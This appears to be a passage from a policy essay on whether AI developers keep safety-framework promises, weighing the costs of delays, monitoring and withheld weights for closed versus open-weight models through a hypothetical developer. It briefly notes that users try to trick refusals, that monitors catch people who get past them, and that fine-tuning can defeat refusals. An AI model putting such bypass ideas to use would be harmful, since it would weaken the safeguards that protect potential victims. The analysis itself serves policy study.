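| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Delays, heavy monitoring, limits on customers | General promise kept, order to halt reinterpreted | The delay, the refusals and the training in good behaviour |
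| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | One cancelled launch | Probably kept | All of it |

OpenAI's framework suggests three arguments a company could make that a dangerous model is safe from misuse: the model refuses harmful requests even when users try to trick it, monitors catch people who get past the refusals, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two, and fine-tuning can defeat the first. A developer that honestly rated an open model High would therefore usually have to withhold its weights, while a closed developer could still sell access to a model with the same rating.

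Suppose Alder sold access to its dangerous model instead of publishing it, and the model was worth $2 billion over a year. A delay of 27 days, like Astra's, would cost about $150 million. That is only about $50 million less than Alder would lose by reinterpreting its promise, but it would be enough for Alder to keep its word. If monitoring also added a fifth to a computing bill of $500 million, the total cost would rise to about $250 million, and Alder would again be tempted to reinterpret its promise. If Alder were an open-weight developer with no way to sell access, keeping the promise would cost the whole $2 billion, ten times the cost of reinterpreting it.

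The examples are also weaker evidence about promises than they seem. A company that hosts a model has commercial reasons to stop customers from using it to attack hospitals or banks, so it might have added many of these safeguards without any framework. A developer of open weights gains less commercially from such safeguards.

An open-weight developer can reduce its loss by keeping the dangerous model on its own servers, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April 2026. This suits a large company with a popular assistant and plenty of computing power. A smaller developer whose customers want to run models on their own machines may have nothing comparable to sell.

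A closed developer can also correct its mistakes after a release. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's system card to stress that finding no failures in its tests did not show the model was reliable in every setting. OpenAI could still add protections if failures appeared, whereas a developer that had posted the weights could only have published the warning.
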